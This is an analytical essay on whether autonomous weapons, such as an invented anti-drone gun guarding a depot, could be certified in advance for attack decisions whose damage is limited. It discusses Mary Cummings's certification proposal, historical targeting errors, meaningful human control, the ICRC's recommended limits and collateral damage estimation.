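# Certifying Autonomous Weapons for Decisions That Can Do Only Limited Damage

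## The proposal and what a reader needs to judge it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. One example is a machine gun that guards an ammunition depot against small drones. A radar and a camera send data to a computer beside the gun. When a drone flies towards the depot, the computer predicts where it will be when the bullets arrive, turns the gun and fires. A commander chose the sector of sky that the gun covers and switched the system on that morning, but nobody approves the burst before the gun fires.

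Governments have argued for more than a decade about what to do with autonomous weapons. Some want to ban them, some want a person to approve every attack, and some hold that the existing law of war is enough. Some engineers and lawyers propose a middle course, in which a machine could make certain decisions to attack by itself, provided that the damage is limited, tests have shown how the machine performs within that limit, and named people answer for what goes wrong. The engineer Mary Cummings, for example, would certify weapons before use instead of controlling each attack.

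The depot is made up, but similar guns are already in use. In October 2026 the Ukrainian air force announced that AI-guided turrets had shot down some of Russia's new jet-powered drones, and a presidential adviser said Kyiv had twelve such turrets, according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*. The air force's spokesman said the turrets have a range of a little over one kilometre and work only in favourable conditions and at a suitable angle of approach.

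It is hard to tell from outside whether a person approves each shot. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) puts the price of one Ukrainian turret at $150,000. Developers quoted by the Kyiv Post say the turret detects, tracks and fires with no soldier involved, but ITC.ua's *Hunter of Shahed* reports that a human has to authorise fire. Both accounts could be right, since software can run the same gun with or without human approval. The main argument for leaving the human out is that there is little time to respond. The Kyiv Post reports that the turret can engage targets flying at up to 800 km/h, a speed at which an aircraft covers a kilometre in four and a half seconds.

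### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above is close to the one in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces. The definition concerns only what happens between activation and attack, so a weapon can meet it without resembling a robot or using modern AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous. Software can "select" a target without deliberating, by comparing sensor data with a stored description and returning one object as the target.

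Newspapers often confuse autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones. The pilot of such a drone may sit a thousand kilometres away, but still watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon.

A guided missile steers itself, sometimes with no contact with the people who launched it, but those people have already chosen its target. The Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous because they are meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a borderline case in which a swarm of drones is sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one at a time under the original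 human choice. The depot gun is clearly not semi-autonomous, because its commander approved a class of targets, small uncrewed aircraft flying towards the depot, and the computer finds the members of that class.

A human-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop while it operates. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the U.S. Congress, gives the usual slang: "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classifies the U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome, and even a sentry gun that its commander can turn off at will as out of the loop, because humans monitor and react so much more slowly than these machines. The Department of Defense has a more useful test, which is that operators must be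 able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. By that test, a guard at the depot with an off switch may well be supervising the gun while it tracks a hovering quadcopter, but may not be when a jet-powered drone comes in, because there may be too little time to intervene.

It is also unsettled whether a weapon's autonomy depends on what it can do or on how an army uses it. Just Security mentions the Altius drone, which can reportedly run a whole attack by itself, although an operator makes the final decision. It concludes that the choice to let the weapon act is part of what makes it autonomous. The chair of the Geneva expert group on these weapons took the opposite view in September 2026. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the group's working description is based on capability, whatever the designers intended. On his reading, a turret that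 can fire by itself would seem to count as autonomous even when a soldier presses a button for every burst.

### The steps of an attack

An attack by the depot gun has five steps: detecting, identifying, selecting, firing and aborting. Detecting means the radar registers something in the air. Identifying means software classes it as a drone and not as a goose or a helicopter. Selecting means choosing one drone to attack, perhaps from six. Aborting means calling the attack off, before the first shot or between bursts, because the object has turned away or something else has entered the line of fire.

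An army can hand these steps to a machine one at a time. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* describes a turret that detects and tracks drones and calculates their path, after which an operator confirms the engagement with one press of a button. Under American policy, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on a single step, the selection of targets. A weapon may find, track, identify and rank potential targets, time the shot and home in, and still be semi-autonomous as long as an operator controls the selection.

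Delegates in Geneva have disagreed over whether the definition should also include identifying targets. An earlier draft by the chair mentioned only selecting and engaging, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS expert group, uses "identify, select, and engage". Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a weapon that selects and engages targets after a soldier identifies them arguably falls outside it.

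Definitions pay less attention to aborting, though it directly affects how much damage a mistake can do. The American directive requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or ask the operator. The Geneva draft calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that disable or destroy themselves. How much the ability to abort helps depends on the weapon. A bullet can't be recalled, so the gun's last chance to abort comes just before each burst, whereas a drone that circles for twenty minutes before it dives can break off at almost any point.

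### Three rules for any attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every weapon in war. Under the Geneva draft, its duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. The legal question about the depot gun is therefore whether the people who switch it on can meet their duties, given what it may do after they turn to other work.

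The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objects. Suppose a television crew's quadcopter strays into the gun's sector. It is small, uncrewed and flying towards the depot, but it is a civilian object and so not a lawful target. The commander needs good grounds to expect that the gun will not fire on it.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. If an enemy drone flying over a block of flats carries only a camera, shooting it down there gains little and may drop wreckage on the residents. If it carries a warhead and is seconds from an ammunition depot, the same risk must be weighed against a much larger gain. The rule therefore applies even to a gun that fires only at drones. In NV's *How Ukrainian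 AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), an air force reserve officer explained that the Kyiv turrets shoot only into the air at moving targets, but that falling fragments can hit homes and a warhead that explodes at window height can cause severe casualties.

Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing the less harmful method, giving warning where possible, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. At the depot, this could mean placing the gun so that it fires over fields. In Kyiv, the authorities tell residents to stay away from windows while the turrets are working. People can take many such precautions days ahead. The proportionality judgement is harder to make in advance because it depends on what the drone is carrying and what lies beneath it at the moment of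 attack.

### The argument in five premises

The proposal concerns limited-damage decisions, which are decisions to attack where people have set technical and operational limits in advance to cap the worst plausible consequences. Certification is a formal finding by a named authority that a given version of a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. The operating envelope is the set of targets, places, times, weather conditions and enemy behaviour that the certificate covers.

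1. For some tasks, people can bound the possible damage.
2. Tests can show that the system meets a stated standard within those bounds.
3. Competent and independent people can set the conditions of use and keep use within them.
4. For every breach, it is possible to name in advance someone who answers for it.
5. Nothing else forbids the delegation.

Therefore states may permit machines to make such decisions.

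The premise about bounds has to hold even when the system goes wrong. The Geneva draft lists limits on types of target, duration, area, and the number of engagements that the weapon can carry out by itself. For the depot, these might mean restricting fire to a sector above empty fields and fixing the supply of ammunition. Some limits are physical, and others are settings. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026), the U.S. Marine Corps has chosen a turret that its maker markets for use against drones but that can also track and target people. Anyone defending the premise for such a gun must show what would keep it limited to drones if the software erred or somebody changed the setting.

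Tests can support the argument only if someone has first written down a standard, such as a maximum rate of wrongful engagements (attacks on a person or object that was not a lawful target). The tests must resemble the war in which the gun will be used, including an enemy who studies it and adapts. For example, if the gun ignores birds, the enemy could build a drone that flies like one. The tests must also cover the version in use, so a software update requires new tests.

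The premise about people contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that those who write the conditions understand the software, the ammunition and the law, and can refuse a certificate without losing contracts or harming their careers. The second is that somebody can keep soldiers to the conditions during a war. A commander who is short of guns will be tempted to move one from the depot to a checkpoint on a busy road, where its certificate does not apply.

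That commander commits a breach in the sense of violating the certificate's conditions, perhaps without any unlawful attack. A breach can also mean a violation of the law of armed conflict, which could occur while everybody complies with the certificate. The premise about responsibility requires a named person for both kinds of breach. It must also be fair to hold that person responsible, which presumably requires that they knew enough and controlled enough to deserve blame. *Warfare* says that the operator who chose to use the weapon is a better candidate for guilt than the tool, yet it can seem unfair to blame the operator for a machine's unpredictable act.

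The last premise is the most open-ended because it is negative. Its defenders must show that no treaty or other law forbids the delegation, and that no moral objection remains once the bounds, tests and named people are in place. Some critics hold that a machine should never select a human being to kill, however rarely it errs. That objection may not apply to a gun that shoots at uncrewed aircraft, so the premise could hold for some delegations and not others.

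The whole argument must likewise succeed for a particular decision in a particular envelope, so its success at the depot would not justify using a weapon at the checkpoint. If a premise fails for some weapon, the argument does not justify using it, though it does not follow that using it is wrong.

### The rivals

A complete ban would prohibit the depot gun. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a preemptive ban, on grounds that include accountability and the difficulty of meeting the rules of distinction and proportionality. Other proposals are narrower. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that people design or use to target humans directly, and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Anews reports that the campaign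 Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Definitions of "meaningful human control" vary, but the demand is that people retain real influence over each use of force. An armed enemy drone seems to be military by nature, so a partial ban of this kind might allow the depot gun. Certification could even be one way of carrying out the restrictions, though its supporters and those of a partial ban disagree about weapons that attack people.

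Relying on existing law alone would let the army that owns the gun operate it as soon as the army concludes that its use is lawful. Turkey put a version of this view on record in Geneva in September 2026, saying that references to human judgement and control in the experts' text create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Under the proposal, the same law applies, but the army's own conclusion is not enough, and the gun also needs a certificate that the army cannot simply award itself. States have not agreed whether to add anything binding. Their November 2026 conference gave experts two more years to draft an instrument and left its legal form open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

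Under case-by-case approval, the gun could do everything except choose to fire, and a soldier would confirm each drone as a target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive does not require this, though many people believe that American forces already work under such a rule. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried a Bloomberg report in which a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Approval lets a person judge the actual quadcopter on the screen, which no certificate can do, but against a fast drone that person has only a few seconds. Certification would place the main human judgement months earlier, when engineers and lawyers have time to examine the gun but can only estimate what it will meet.

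## Certifying a weapon before use instead of controlling each attack

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to the meaningful human control that campaigners wanted over every weapon. She argued that the pilots and drone operators who are supposed to exercise that control often have too little time and information to do it well. She thought people make their most useful decisions earlier, when they choose what to attack and under what conditions.

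### Two layers of approval

Cummings divides target identification into two layers. At the strategic layer, a decision maker, usually senior, certifies that a building or person is a lawful target and states the conditions under which it remains one. At the design layer, tests establish whether the weapon is more likely than a human to succeed in identifying and engaging that target. The weapon must also adapt to changes on the battlefield and follow the rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fire. Manufacturers and armed services would have to prove all this, along with safeguards against hacking, to international standards that did not yet exist. She would also end manufacturers' protection from liability for accidents.

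At the depot, the strategic layer would include the commander's approval of a class of targets and any conditions, such as that no friendly drones are using that sector. The other layer is the gun's ability to pick out the approved targets, and tests would show whether it does this better than a soldier. Either layer can fail while the other works. The gun could mistake geese for drones under a sensible order, or identify targets accurately under a bad one.

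The depot example also does not quite fit her scheme. A weapon sent to attack one particular bridge that an official has approved only has to find it, but when a commander approves a description, the gun has to decide which objects fit. A description like "drones flying towards the depot" does not settle whether a given drone is hostile. A more general description leaves more of the strategic decision to the machine.

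### The embassy and the helicopters

Cummings builds her case on two real attacks in which people were in charge throughout. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided munitions, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The weapon worked, but it had the wrong coordinates. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the agency director's testimony to Congress, the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency some 300 metres away. (Cummings describes it as a warehouse about 500 yards away.)

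An intelligence officer had the target's street address but no map that showed the building, so the officer estimated its position with a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate locations. The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings, and nobody asked how the position had been estimated. Military reviewers then checked the coordinates against a database, in a process the CIA's director called circular. The databases meant to flag nearby embassies still listed the Chinese embassy about four miles away, at an address it had left in 1996.

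Cummings rightly reads the embassy strike as a mistake at the strategic layer, but the example is awkward for her because that is where she wants the most important human decisions made. The layer failed even though the planners had been considering the target since March, and a certified missile would have destroyed the embassy just as precisely. She adds that the line of accountability in such cases is quite clear. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the director and the deputy defense secretary accepted responsibility, but the director also said that no single organisation or individual had caused the mistake.

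Closer human control of the attack, such as a pilot watching through a camera in the bomb's nose, would probably not have saved the embassy, because satellite images showed no flags or seals on the building. Another intelligence officer came closer to stopping the attack. He had heard of the target by chance, remembered that the supply agency was a block away, and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the bombing. On the day of the bombing he called again, learnt that the aircraft was already on its way, and failed to make his doubt understood. When an attack is approved in advance, there must be some way for late information to reach a person who can cancel it.

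The other attack took place over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, when two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a zone closed to Iraqi aircraft shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the auditors of the U.S. Congress, describes how the F-15 pilots tried and failed to identify the helicopters electronically. They twice reported this to the AWACS, a radar aircraft that controlled traffic in the zone. Its crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots. Each pilot then made a single pass, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, and the wingman did not say that he could not confirm this.

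Cummings attributes this to the pressure of judging a moving, unknown object in a hurry. She cites research showing that fighters under time pressure fail to weigh all the relevant information. But officials of the operation told the auditors that they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency. The auditors also found that the pilots had not reported the unknown aircraft, as required, to a command team aboard the AWACS, which had the authority to stop the attack. The director of operations had repeated that requirement about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an interception.

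So the pilots seem to have created at least some of the time pressure themselves, which makes the shooting weaker evidence than Cummings suggests that people cannot control such attacks. It more strongly suggests that a person who sees the target and presses the button may have little real control if someone else has the decisive fact. A machine in the pilots' place would also have lacked that fact, and would have done better only if its designers had made it hold fire when in doubt or if someone had connected it to the AWACS crew's information.

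### Buildings and moving targets

In 2019 Cummings thought machines were ready to attack static, mapped targets but not targets that move or appear unexpectedly. Her example for static targets is the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of about a metre. It uses digitised maps of the scene, a form of computer vision that involves no machine learning and that she calls highly reliable. Each missile costs about $1 million, and planning a strike takes a lot of time and labour. She concludes that the missile does this job better than a pilot, who gets tired, has to watch for anti-aircraft missiles while steering to the release point, and has not chosen the target anyway.

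A vehicle that turns up near the front is harder, because someone or something must first recognise it. The U.S. military had spent more than 20 years on automatic target recognition, and Cummings reported slow progress and many false alarms. She reproduced results from a deep-learning program, which learns from many examples, that had trouble recognising a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses. Overturned vehicles are rare on ordinary roads but common in war. She therefore wanted people to keep recognising such targets for now.

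The Tomahawk example does not fully support Cummings's argument. A person picks the building, so by the usual definition the missile is not an autonomous weapon. (Cummings defines autonomy as the ability to make decisions under uncertainty, and calls the Tomahawk a hybrid.) Its accuracy shows that a machine can carry out a human choice, not that it can make one. The facts about a building can also change after an official has approved the strike. If families take shelter in a warehouse, the missile will hit it just as accurately. Cummings seems to recognise the problem, since she imagines a future weapon that detects a child in the last few seconds and diverts itself.

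A target's movement is a poor guide to how hard it is to judge. The depot gun's targets move fast, but against an open sky with little else in it. A van parked in a village street may be much harder to judge, even though it doesn't move. Cummings writes that the level of uncertainty is what matters, and her line works better if we base it on uncertainty, by asking how many things the weapon could mistake for its target and how quickly the facts that made the attack lawful could change.

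### Machine vision since 2019

Seven years ago, Cummings judged that machine vision would not meet her standard in the near future. Engineers have since replaced the programs she was judging, but she reaches the same conclusion with newer evidence in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 conference paper. She accepts that AI could successfully strike a building on a sunny day, but says that mistakes become more likely as a situation becomes more dynamic and uncertain. The paper is mainly about generative AI, which produces text and images, and she would keep it out of weapon control until researchers can predict when it will make things up. Many of her test scores come from GPT-4 and image generators of the same period, so they are weak evidence about the models that armies could buy in late 2026.

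Armies rarely publish their failures, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, studied self-driving cars. In half of the Californian crashes she counted for 2023, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly after the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist. A third followed an unexpected action by another road user. The car missed an object in 10 per cent of the crashes and planned badly in 7 per cent.

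These are shares of all crashes, so we can't infer from them how often the cars crash or whether a human driver would crash less. The classification is also uncertain. Her 2025 paper has twice as many crashes from false detections as from missed ones, while the 2026 figures imply five times as many, perhaps because they include crashes where a false detection was only a possible cause. A car in San Francisco also encounters far more varied situations than a gun that watches a patch of sky. Still, the crashes support her argument for physical tests. Engineers had anticipated the missed objects and the bad plans, but they discovered the two largest categories only after the cars were driving on real roads. An army that tested a weapon only in simulation might miss similar faults.

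Others share her worry about unfamiliar situations. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, warns that nobody can reliably predict how machine-learning systems will behave outside their training conditions. It objects to plans to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to cities and ground combat. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that generative AI can handle the novel situations that arise in war.

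More hopeful writers tend to have narrower tasks in mind. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks to an international Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) agreed that machine-learning systems can be very unreliable, but said that weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, such as a close-in gun that defends ships. The NSCAI, a commission that advised the U.S. government, said in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that better target recognition could reduce misidentification, the leading cause of inadvertent attacks. Someone could accept both the worried and the hopeful claims and still certify the depot gun.

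### What meaningful human control could mean

Cummings's main objection to meaningful human control is that nobody agrees on what it means. It might mean that a person launches the weapon, possibly from thousands of miles away. It might mean that a person watches until impact and can call off the attack, or that a person gives final approval to each target. Control might also mean understanding the weapon. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, quotes a 2021 Red Cross recommendation to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Conroy similarly says that commanders must know enough about how a weapon works, and why, to be morally and legally responsible for deploying it.

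Whether the depot gun passes depends on which version of human control is required. If launching is enough, it passes because the commander switches it on in the morning. If someone must be able to call off the attack, the result depends on whether the guard has time to react. If a person must approve each target, the gun fails because it fires by itself. If understanding is enough, it passes as long as the commander knows what it will fire at and when it is likely to go wrong. So Cummings is right that the phrase alone settles very little.

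But a treaty could specify which version it requires for which weapons. The law of armed conflict already contains words like "excessive" and "feasible", and armies work with them. Her own proposal is no more precise. It also contains the word "meaningful", and "better than humans in similar circumstances" needs at least as much explanation.

Her more serious complaint is that control during an attack often doesn't work, however we define it. She notes that even an attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act, and a drone flying at 800 km/h covers about 110 metres in that time. In her 2025 paper, Cummings adds that operators tend to follow a machine's recommendation without question, especially when their workload is high. This tendency is called automation bias. These are good objections to relying on a person to approve or stop a very fast attack. They apply much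 less to a person supervising a drone that circles for twenty minutes, and hardly at all to a commander who understands the weapon and sets its limits beforehand. If setting limits beforehand in this way counts as control, certification is one way to achieve it, and the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest.

Some weapons are too fast to supervise and too unreliable to certify. Cummings argued in 2019 that people should keep control wherever the technology was not good enough, and wrote in 2026 that weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight. Together these claims seem to imply that nobody should use such a weapon for a task it cannot do reliably. She instead calls for much better testing if countries want to use these weapons, and thinks a ban on AI in weapons is impractical because the same software runs home devices and plans airliner routes. That reason is weak,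 since states ban chlorine as a weapon but still use it to treat water.

### Whether approval can come in advance

A defender of closer control can reply that nobody approving a weapon in advance can foresee the circumstances of a particular attack. Suppose an authority certifies the depot gun in March. In June a river floods, and a rescue team starts flying quadcopters over the fields beside the depot. The gun works as it did in the tests and fires on the rescuers' drones. A soldier who had to approve each shot might have heard about the flood and held fire. Blanchard and colleagues add that the weapon's behaviour is predictable only to a degree, especially if it adapts to its surroundings, and that operators know less about the situation during long missions.

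Cummings could answer that people certify the conditions of an attack as well as the target. The certificate could require the commander to ask each morning whether anyone else is flying nearby, and to leave the gun off if so. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that a weapon's hardware and software limit how unpredictable it can be. Time limits, geographical limits and remote deactivation can narrow the range of what it might do further. Cummings could also point to the F-15 pilots, who lacked crucial information even though they were present at the attack.

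It is a good answer, but it concedes a role for human control, because the commander's morning check is a form of control exercised once a day instead of once a shot. The two sides would then be arguing about how long an approval may last before someone checks again. A day might be reasonable at a remote depot, but on a road that soldiers and civilians share, the facts can change within seconds, and no one can renew an approval that fast.

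An instruction to stop when conditions change works only if the weapon can detect the change by itself, which can be very difficult. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car made by Cruise. The car braked, struck her, failed to detect that she was underneath it, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

### Better than which human?

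Cummings would certify a weapon for moving targets only if it proved significantly better than humans in similar circumstances. Whether a weapon meets that standard depends on which humans it is compared with, what they know and which mistakes count. Suppose testers send 900 drones that imitate the enemy's and 100 harmless aircraft, like those television crews fly, towards the depot. The figures below are invented.

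| Who decides to fire | Harmless aircraft fired on (of 100) | Enemy drones missed (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| The gun alone | 3 | 45 |
| A soldier with the gun's screen | 6 | 180 |
| A soldier with the screen and a telephone line to air traffic control | 1 | 200 |

The gun stops more drones and fires on fewer harmless aircraft than the soldier who has only the screen. Compared with the soldier who can telephone, it stops 155 more drones but fires on three times as many harmless aircraft. It therefore does better than that soldier if the testers count all errors, with 48 to the soldier's 201, but worse if they count only wrongful engagements.

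The F-15 pilots were like the soldier with only a screen. If the AWACS crew had passed on what it knew, the pilots would have been like the soldier with the telephone. A machine that merely outperformed the pilots as they were that day would not have achieved much. It seems fairest to compare a weapon with the best arrangement the army could feasibly use in its place, since the law already requires attackers to take feasible precautions. If a telephone line is feasible, the weapon should be compared with the soldier who has one. If it is also feasible to send the air traffic data straight to the gun, the testers should repeat the trial with the data connected.

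The choice of which errors to count matters just as much. A missed drone could blow up the depot and kill people nearby, so the right-hand column matters too. But someone has to decide how many fewer missed drones would justify one more wrongful engagement, and testing can't determine this number. The Tomahawk's advantage over a pilot depends on a similar choice, because Cummings measures how accurately each hits the assigned point. If she measured how often each hits a lawful target, the missile and the pilot would have done equally badly in Belgrade.

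Testers also have to be clear about whether they are measuring the weapon alone or the weapon with human help. Cummings calls claims that AI drives better than people false, because remote operators help every self-driving car. "False" is too strong, but the driving record of a car with remote help doesn't show how the car would do alone. Likewise, if a soldier helps the gun during its tests, the certificate should require a soldier to help during its use.

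An autonomous gun and a soldier with the same error rate may not be equally dangerous. Soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a fault in the gun's software would be present at every depot that used it. Waymo, for example, had to recall all its self-driving cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses. An enemy who discovered a fault in the gun at one depot could also exploit it at all the others.

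## What can count as limited damage

A gun that shoots down a television crew's quadcopter has done limited damage in almost any sense of "limited". Other cases are harder to classify, because the word can mean that the expected harm is low, that even the worst case is not very bad, that only objects are damaged, or that people can undo the harm.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose one weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance per activation of destroying an airliner carrying 200 people. Its expected harm is 0.002 deaths per activation. Another weapon has a 1 in 100 chance per activation of killing one person and cannot kill more than one, so its expected harm is 0.01 deaths. The first weapon does a fifth as much harm on average, but its worst case is 200 times as bad.

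A weapon that attacks only objects can still harm people who are inside the object, beside it or dependent on it. The American directive exempts some weapons that use non-lethal force against objects from senior review. Reversible interference can also cause serious harm. When a jammer cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the link returns once the jammer is switched off, but if the drone was carrying blood to a clinic, the patient may not be able to wait. Irreversible damage, on the other hand, can be limited. If the depot gun destroys a television crew's quadcopter, the army can buy the crew a new one.

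The proposal relies mainly on the worst case. Expected harm depends on a measured error rate, which may be wrong, whereas a cap on the damage holds whatever the error rate is. It is hard to decide which worst cases are plausible, since almost any weapon could cause a catastrophe through a long enough chain of accidents. One workable test is to assume that the software does the most harmful thing the hardware allows, and to count only the limits that would still hold. An ammunition box with room for only 20 bursts would count, but an instruction in the same software to stop after 20 would not.

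### Eight limits

The settings below are invented, but they show what an army could do at the depot and what each limit would achieve.

| Limit | Possible setting | What it caps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Small uncrewed aircraft | What the gun attacks when it recognises things correctly | Anything it mistakes for a drone |
| Area | A sector above empty fields | Who is likely to be near a target | Bullets and wreckage that land elsewhere |
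| Duration | 12 hours | How much can change before somebody checks | Sudden changes |
| Number of attacks | 20 per activation | The total damage one gun can do | Damage by other guns |
| Warhead size | Solid bullets | The damage each shot can do | Whatever the target is carrying |
| Absence of civilians | Fenced land, closed airspace | How many people a mistake can hurt | People who come in anyway |
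| Automatic shutdown | Power cuts out if the radar fails | How long a detected fault can last | Faults that nothing detects |
| Human power to abort | A guard with an off switch | Damage after the guard notices a problem | Damage before that |

Some of these limits do little without others. A cap of 20 attacks doesn't limit damage enough if a single attack could bring down an airliner, so it also requires closed airspace or a gun too small to reach one. The area limit depends on suitable ammunition, because the mount controls only where the gun points, and a heavy machine-gun bullet that misses can land several kilometres away.

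An enemy who knows about the cap can exploit it by sending 20 cheap decoys before the real drones. The army could respond by letting the guard reset the counter. The cap would then require somebody to check what the gun has been doing after every 20 attacks, which may be the best use for it.

The power to abort is least useful against fast targets. According to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and designers may have to make weapons work at human speed. At that speed the depot gun would be too slow to stop jet-powered drones, but the army could set different rules for different targets. The gun could fire automatically only at objects moving faster than 400 km/h, which excludes quadcopters and practically all helicopters, and require the guard's approval for anything slower. This would probably protect the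 television crew better than improving image recognition would, because radar measures speed much more reliably than software identifies an aircraft's purpose.

### What the Red Cross recommends

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for limits of this kind since 2021. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are too unpredictable, and restrict all others. A restricted weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Its users would have to limit how long it operates, over how large an area, and how many attacks it makes. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise it and be able to intervene in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

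The main reason for these limits is that users of an autonomous weapon don't know what will trigger an attack, or exactly when and where, but are still legally required to judge whether each attack is lawful. The ICRC concludes that they must assess beforehand every attack the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. They can do this only if the possibilities are few. Because the limits are meant to make a commander's judgement possible, a weapon that could do very little damage would still not be limited enough if its user had no idea what would set it off.

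This also explains the restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only while their location, purpose or use by soldiers makes them so. A civilian lorry that carries troops to the front stops being a target when the army gives it back, but a weapon that recognises the lorry by its shape cannot detect who is using it. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon built to detect the signature of a military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one built to detect the utility trucks soldiers have taken over may well attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

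This restriction is somewhat hard to apply at the depot. A jet-powered attack drone is military by nature, but a quadcopter from a shop could film a wedding or scout for the enemy, which makes it more like the lorry. The speed rule would help here too, since it would leave quadcopters to the guard.

Conroy doubts that focusing on predictability is useful. She points out that people with different military objectives will disagree about what is predictable enough. She adds that people arguably planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms of current wars in detail, using limited AI that did exactly what they asked. This is a good argument against assuming that a predictable weapon is acceptable. But the ICRC needs only the weaker claim that users who can't foresee a weapon's effects can't limit them.

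States have tried limits like these on mines. The ICRC considers mines that explode on contact to be rudimentary autonomous weapons, because a person or vehicle sets them off without any further human decision. In 1996 states agreed on restrictions that included fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines stayed active. A year later, most states decided that these restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned them, but did not ban anti-vehicle mines. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is designed to detect and attack a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

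States have accepted some limits and rejected others as inadequate, and one difference may be how much upkeep the limits need. Someone has to keep mending a fence around a minefield, perhaps for decades after the soldiers have left, while the number of submunitions in a shell stays the same without maintenance. This favours limits built into a weapon over limits that a busy army has to maintain.

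### Estimating damage before a strike

Armed forces already estimate collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property, before many strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes an American method with five levels, though commands now use a classified successor. An analyst first checks whether someone has positively identified the target and which civilians and civilian objects the weapon's effects could reach. The analyst then draws a hazard area around the target. Its radius combines the distance at which the warhead can do harm with the likely errors in locating and hitting the target.

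If nothing civilian is inside the hazard area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Suppose the radius is 100 metres and there is a house 80 metres from the target. The estimate is "high", so the analyst moves to the next level and looks for a way to shrink the area, such as a smaller warhead or a fuse that makes the bomb explode underground. If a different bomb has a radius of 60 metres, the estimate becomes low, provided the pilot uses that bomb. If no such change is enough, the analyst goes on to the fifth level and estimates the number of civilian casualties. Under the 2015 rules, a higher authority had to make the decision if that number was above the cut-off for the operation.

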